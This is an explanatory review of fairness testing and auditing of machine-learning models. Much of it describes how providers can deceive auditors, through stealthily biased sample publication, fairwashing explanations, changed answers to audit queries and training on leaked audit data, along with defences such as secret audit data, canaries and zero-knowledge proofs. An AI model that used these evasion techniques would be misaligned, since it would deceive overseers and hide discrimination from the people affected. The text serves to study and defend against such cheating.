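A narrow form of individual fairness requires that two people who differ only in the protected attribute get the same decision. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced Themis, a tool that tests this by generating random pairs of records that differ only in that attribute. The paper found that discrimination was common even in software explicitly designed to be fair.

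Random search is slow when discrimination is slight. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants from 0 to 100, approves those with at least 50, and deducts two points from women's scores. The deduction changes the decision only for women who would otherwise score between 50 and 52. If scores are evenly spread, about 2% of random records reveal it. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) similarly says that Themis is more efficient on systems that discriminate more.

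Later tools guide the search. A more recent survey, also called *Fairness Testing* (2022), explains that Aequitas starts with random records, then makes small changes to the other attributes of each record that failed. It also learns which attributes are most worth changing. ADF, the tool in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021), uses a technique from attacks on classifiers, following the model's gradient to move records towards the decision boundary. For the lender, this moves scores towards 50, where a two-point deduction can change the answer. Using gradients requires access to the model's internals.

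*Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (2018) used symbolic execution, which analyses a model's decision paths to find inputs that would lead to a different answer. The paper found that Themis had counted duplicate cases. After these were removed, the paper's method did better than Themis in all but one comparison, and its directed search was effective 37% of the time.

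Guided search finds failures for developers to investigate, but the number it finds does not measure how biased a model is. ADF could collect thousands of failing pairs from the lender's model, even though the deduction affects only about one woman in 50. Random testing estimates that share, provided the random records resemble real applicants.

The main objection is that generated pairs may describe people who could not exist. If a tool changes only the sex of someone listed as a husband, a strange answer to the new record may not affect any real applicant. *Latent Imitator* (2023) points out that earlier tools could not guarantee legitimate or natural records. Its tool searches the compressed internal representation of a model that generates data, to try to keep the records realistic.

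Even with realistic records, a lender can pass any test that changes only the applicant's recorded sex by deleting that column. Changing a column the model does not use cannot change its output, even if other columns reveal the applicant's sex. The hiring test by Karvonen and Marks partly avoided this problem by changing names and other signs of race or gender, but someone still has to decide which signs to change.

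### Proving that no failure exists

*Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) notes that a search that finds no failures does not prove that there are none. Formal verification covers all possible inputs at once. In a decision tree, each endpoint gives one answer to a block of inputs, such as everyone under 30 with an income above $50,000. A verifier can take each pair of endpoints with opposite answers and check whether changing only the recorded sex could move an applicant from one to the other. If this is impossible for every pair, changing an applicant's recorded sex can never change the answer.

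Suppose a tree treats men and women differently only when their income is between $49,900 and $50,000. If test incomes are spread evenly from zero to $100,000, 1,000 random tests have a 37% chance of all missing this band. A verifier will find the band and can prove that everyone outside it gets equal treatment.

The method is much harder to apply to neural networks. A common type of network also divides its inputs into blocks, but *FairProof* notes that the number of blocks grows exponentially with the number of hidden neurons. Like pair testing, verification misses bias that arises when the model infers sex from other columns.

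### Inviting outsiders to find bias

Security teams also rely on people to find weaknesses that their tools miss. In red-teaming, people attack a system with its owner's permission. Brito and colleagues' jailbreak tests, which compared how well language models protect different groups, show how this can work for bias. Flaw disclosure lets outsiders report what they find, such as the skewed sentiment model in the AVID database, and a bounty rewards them for doing so.

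Twitter held what it called the first algorithmic bias bounty in 2021. The target was a model that cropped photos around whomever it predicted people would want to see first. Users had noticed that it chose white faces over Black ones, according to The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021). Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* says that the company's own assessment confirmed unequal treatment, and that Twitter began showing uncropped photos in May 2021. The contest opened on 30 July and lasted about a week. Tech Brew (2021) reported that entrants had access to the model's code.

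The winner showed that the model preferred slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces. DesignTAXI's *Twitter Pays User $3,500 For Showing Its AI Favors Slimmer People* quotes Twitter's summaries of other entries. The second-placed team found that the model cropped elderly and disabled people out of photos. The third-placed entrant used bilingual memes to show that the model favoured Latin script over Arabic. Another entrant won a prize for showing that the model preferred emoji with light skin.

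These results show that a bounty can find types of bias that a fixed list of groups would miss. The bank's list, for example, includes sex, age and skin tone but not body shape, disability or script. However, the winning entries do not establish whether an error rate is within a limit, so a developer would still have to measure the error rate for each type of bias they identify. A contest that found no bias would, like a failed attack, be only weak evidence that the system meets the requirement.

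AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* criticized Twitter for choosing a relatively unimportant algorithm. Anyone could already test the cropping by posting pictures from a dummy account, but outsiders had no comparable access to the algorithms that arrange the timeline or match users to advertisements. It also noted that the five winners shared only $7,000. Twitter had little to lose from the findings because it had already begun to abandon cropping.

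### Publishing only flattering data

A supplier may find it cheaper to fool an auditor than to fix a product, so the threat model for an audit treats the supplier as the attacker. The supplier wants to pass without changing what customers get, knows the fairness measure and its limit, and controls much of the evidence.

One way to cheat is to publish a misleading selection of genuine decisions. Suppose a lender approves 70% of men and 50% of women. If it publishes 100 decisions for each group, with 60 approvals in each, the published data will show no gap. A crude selection may be easy to spot, because the published applicants might be richer or older than applicants overall. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) presents an algorithm that avoids this. It fixes the number of approvals and refusals for each group, then picks records so that the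 published applicants resemble the full set as closely as possible. It measures resemblance by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other.

They tested it on a simulated lender with these approval rates, which depended only on income and group. The lender published 200 of 1,000 decisions. A detector used a standard statistical test to compare the incomes in the published records with those of 200 other applicants, whose decisions it did not have. At an approval rate of 60% in both groups, the test flagged the published sample about 5% of the time, as often as it would flag an honest random sample. The trick also worked on the COMPAS criminal records and the Adult census data, where the published records were about as close to the reference data as a random sample would be.

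Fukuchi and colleagues conclude that such fraud is very difficult to detect, but in the simulated case the difficulty depends on the samples being small. The lender's decisions follow a fixed income cutoff, so changing a group's approval rate by ten points also changes the share of its published applicants above that cutoff by ten points. With about 100 people per group in each sample, the test only detects differences of around 19 points. With 1,000 per group, it would detect differences of about six points and would usually catch the lender. A lender whose decisions are partly random would be harder to catch, because the same applicant could be approved or refused.

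An auditor could avoid the problem by choosing the records itself or by collecting decisions directly from customers.

### Explanations that hide discrimination

A company can also mislead auditors by explaining its decisions with a simple rule that is fairer than the model, which researchers call fairwashing. Suppose a lender's model approves 50% of men and 30% of women. A rule that approves 40% of each can agree with the model on 90% of decisions by switching 10% of all men from approved to refused and 10% of all women from refused to approved. The rule looks like an accurate summary, but the decisions it gets wrong account for the model's entire 20-point gap in approval rates.

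LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods, run a model on many altered copies of a record to find which changes affect the answer. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) lists work by Slack and colleagues among the attacks on such methods. The altered copies often look unlike real records, so a dishonest developer can build a model that detects them and applies a harmless rule to them while it discriminates against real applicants. An explanation is therefore weak evidence of fairness unless the auditor also tests the model's decisions.

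### Two changed answers in 400

The most direct way to cheat is to answer auditors differently from customers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated how many answers a provider has to change. Changing one answer about a group of n people moves that group's approval rate by 1/n, so changes in the smallest group have the greatest effect. To reduce a demographic parity gap from d to a permitted ε, the provider has to change at least

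(d − ε) · n_min

answers, where n_min is the number of people from the smaller group in the audit. In an audit of 400 people split evenly between two groups, changing two answers hides one percentage point of unfairness. If the smaller group has only 40 people, four changes can hide ten points.

Godinot and colleagues describe a case of a company responding to an auditor's queries. In 2025, Reuters reported that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its Ad Library, a searchable collection of advertisements. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The deletions made the platform look cleaner in the regulators' searches, but those searches did not show whether scams had become rarer elsewhere. The case concerned fraud, but a lender could manipulate a bias test in the same way if it knew which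 applicants were part of the test.

### Checking answers against private knowledge

An auditor can look for suspicious answers by comparing a provider's answers with a labelled dataset, such as applicants whose repayment history the auditor knows. In the method Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studied, the auditor flags the provider if too many answers disagree with the labels.

The audit dataset has to be secret. If the provider knows which answers the auditor would find plausible, it can choose a set that is both plausible and fair, so a public benchmark gives no protection. The provider can still cheat on a secret dataset, because even an honest provider's model makes mistakes and the auditor has to tolerate some. Suppose the auditor tolerates errors on 15% of 1,000 people, half from each group, and the provider's model errs on 12%. The provider can change 30 answers without being flagged,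 even if every change is a new mistake, and so hide six percentage points of unfairness. It can hide more if some of the changes happen to correct mistakes.

In experiments on census records and photographs of celebrities, the provider could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points by applying ordinary fairness interventions only to the answers it gave the auditor. When Garcia Bourrée and colleagues increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 queries, the provider could no longer hide any unfairness in predicting whether someone in a photograph was smiling, but it could still hide some in the other three cases. Smiling is easy to recognize, so an honest provider's model makes few mistakes and the auditor can set a strict threshold. Predicting employment from census data is harder, and lending is probably more like that.

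This method cannot detect manipulation if the true labels already satisfy demographic parity, because the provider can then make its answers look fair without moving them away from the labels. It also requires private data that the provider has not seen. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) tries to relax this requirement by checking two sources for consistency.

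### Hiding the auditor's questions

Godinot and colleagues proposed hiding from the provider which answers the auditor will use. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of candidates, and the provider commits to an answer for each. The auditor then picks a random subset and retrieves only those answers, using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides which database entries someone reads. The auditor also includes "canaries", people for whom it already knows the model's real answer, perhaps from using the public service. If the provider's answer for a canary differs from the known one, the provider has cheated.

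The next table shows the probability of catching a provider that tries to hide half of its gap, when the auditor has 50 canaries.

| Data and groups | Changed answers, ordinary audit | Changed answers, hidden audit | Caught, ordinary audit | Caught, hidden audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card customers, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
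| Social media posts, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The improvement depends on how cautious the provider is. The set of candidates was twice as large as the audit, so hiding the same share of the gap would take twice as many changes but affect the same percentage of answers. A canary would then be no more likely to expose the changes. The rest of the increase in changes comes from the assumption that a provider who can't see the sample will remove the whole gap to be safe. A provider willing to take a larger risk of failing could change fewer answers.

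The cryptography takes little time, with each retrieval taking about a millisecond for the smallest database tested and under four seconds for the largest. Detecting cheating when one group is small is a harder problem. In the last row of the table, the smaller group makes up about 8% of the data and the gap is under one point, so the provider needs few changes and will almost certainly escape detection. The provider also knows the full set of candidates and can treat everyone in it better than its other customers.

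### Proofs that keep the model secret

An auditor with full access to a model could avoid some of these problems, but companies rarely want to reveal their models. Two cryptographic tools can help an auditor check a model that stays secret. The first is a commitment, a code the company publishes that reveals nothing about the model but prevents the company from replacing it later without being detected. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement about the committed model is true without revealing anything else about it.

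FairProof uses both to give each customer a certificate of individual fairness, calculated from the distance to the decision boundary. On a German credit dataset, a certificate took an average of 1.17 minutes to produce and was 43.5 kilobytes. Checking one takes seconds. But the largest networks in these tests had only two hidden layers, with eight and two neurons, and the method may not be practical for very large models. The certificate also covers one customer at a time, so it cannot show whether the lender approves men and women at equal rates.

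Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, designed a system for group fairness. It works in three phases:

1. The company commits to its model and proves that the gap between groups is below a limit on a calibration dataset.
2. Customers use the model as usual. Each customer sends the auditor a code that locks in the query and the answer without revealing them.
3. The company proves to the auditor that the gap is also below the limit on customers' queries. It also proves, for a random sample, that the answers came from the committed model and that the records are unaltered.

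The last phase protects against a company that picks an unrepresentative calibration dataset or switches models after certification. Checking only a random sample of records reduces the work. If a company has altered 1% of its records, 300 random checks will catch it about 95% of the time, whether it has 10,000 customers or ten million. But small groups need more checks, as they do against poisoning, because altering 1% of all records can hide a ten-point gap for a group that makes up a tenth of customers.

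| System | Largest model | Time added for each customer | Other proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof, as measured by Franzese and colleagues | 130 parameters | 236 seconds | 80 seconds per query |
| OATH | 42.5 million parameters | 0.23 seconds | 9.7 seconds per query, on average |

*FairZK* (2025) reports producing a fairness proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. The method calculates fairness from the model's parameters and aggregated information about its inputs, not from a specific dataset, so the proof is only as informative as that aggregated information.

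OATH assumes that the company, the auditor and the customers do not collude, that neither the company nor the auditor invents customers, and that customers describe themselves truthfully. Otherwise, a lender could narrow its measured gender gap by inventing thousands of female applicants and approving them all, without lending to any more real women. Franzese and colleagues leave such fraud to other safeguards, such as legal penalties and identity checks.

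### Why the test data must be new

A correct proof can still certify an unfair model if the company sees the audit data in advance. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a company could exploit this even if it must also prove that it trained the model correctly. The company adds the audit records to its training data with random labels, so that men and women get about the same mix of answers. Around each record, it adds slightly altered copies whose labels depend only on sex. A decision tree trained on these data memorizes the audit records and bases its answers for nearly everyone else on sex.

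On three datasets, the resulting trees had a demographic parity gap close to zero in the audit and close to 100 percentage points on new data. This version would fail a serious accuracy test because of the random labels. However, a similar attack on accuracy produced a model that was over 99% accurate in the audit and under 30% accurate on new data. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not reliably reveal the forgery.

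Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Some of these do not specify when the company sees the audit data, but suggest using public datasets. FairProof and OATH resist the attack because they check the model on customers' queries, which the company can't know when it commits to the model.

Their remedy for the other schemes is to have the company commit to its model before the auditor draws new test data. The company then proves its result on that data. For accuracy, they calculate that 10,000 new cases are enough to keep the chance of wrongly passing a model below 0.1% if its true error rate is more than four percentage points above the limit. A two-point margin takes 40,000 cases.

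The auditor can't safely reuse the cases, because the company sees them during the proof and could train its next model on them. If a lender updates its model four times a year and each audit needs 770 people per group, the auditor has to find more than 3,000 new people from every group each year. That may be more than the number of people from a small minority who apply.
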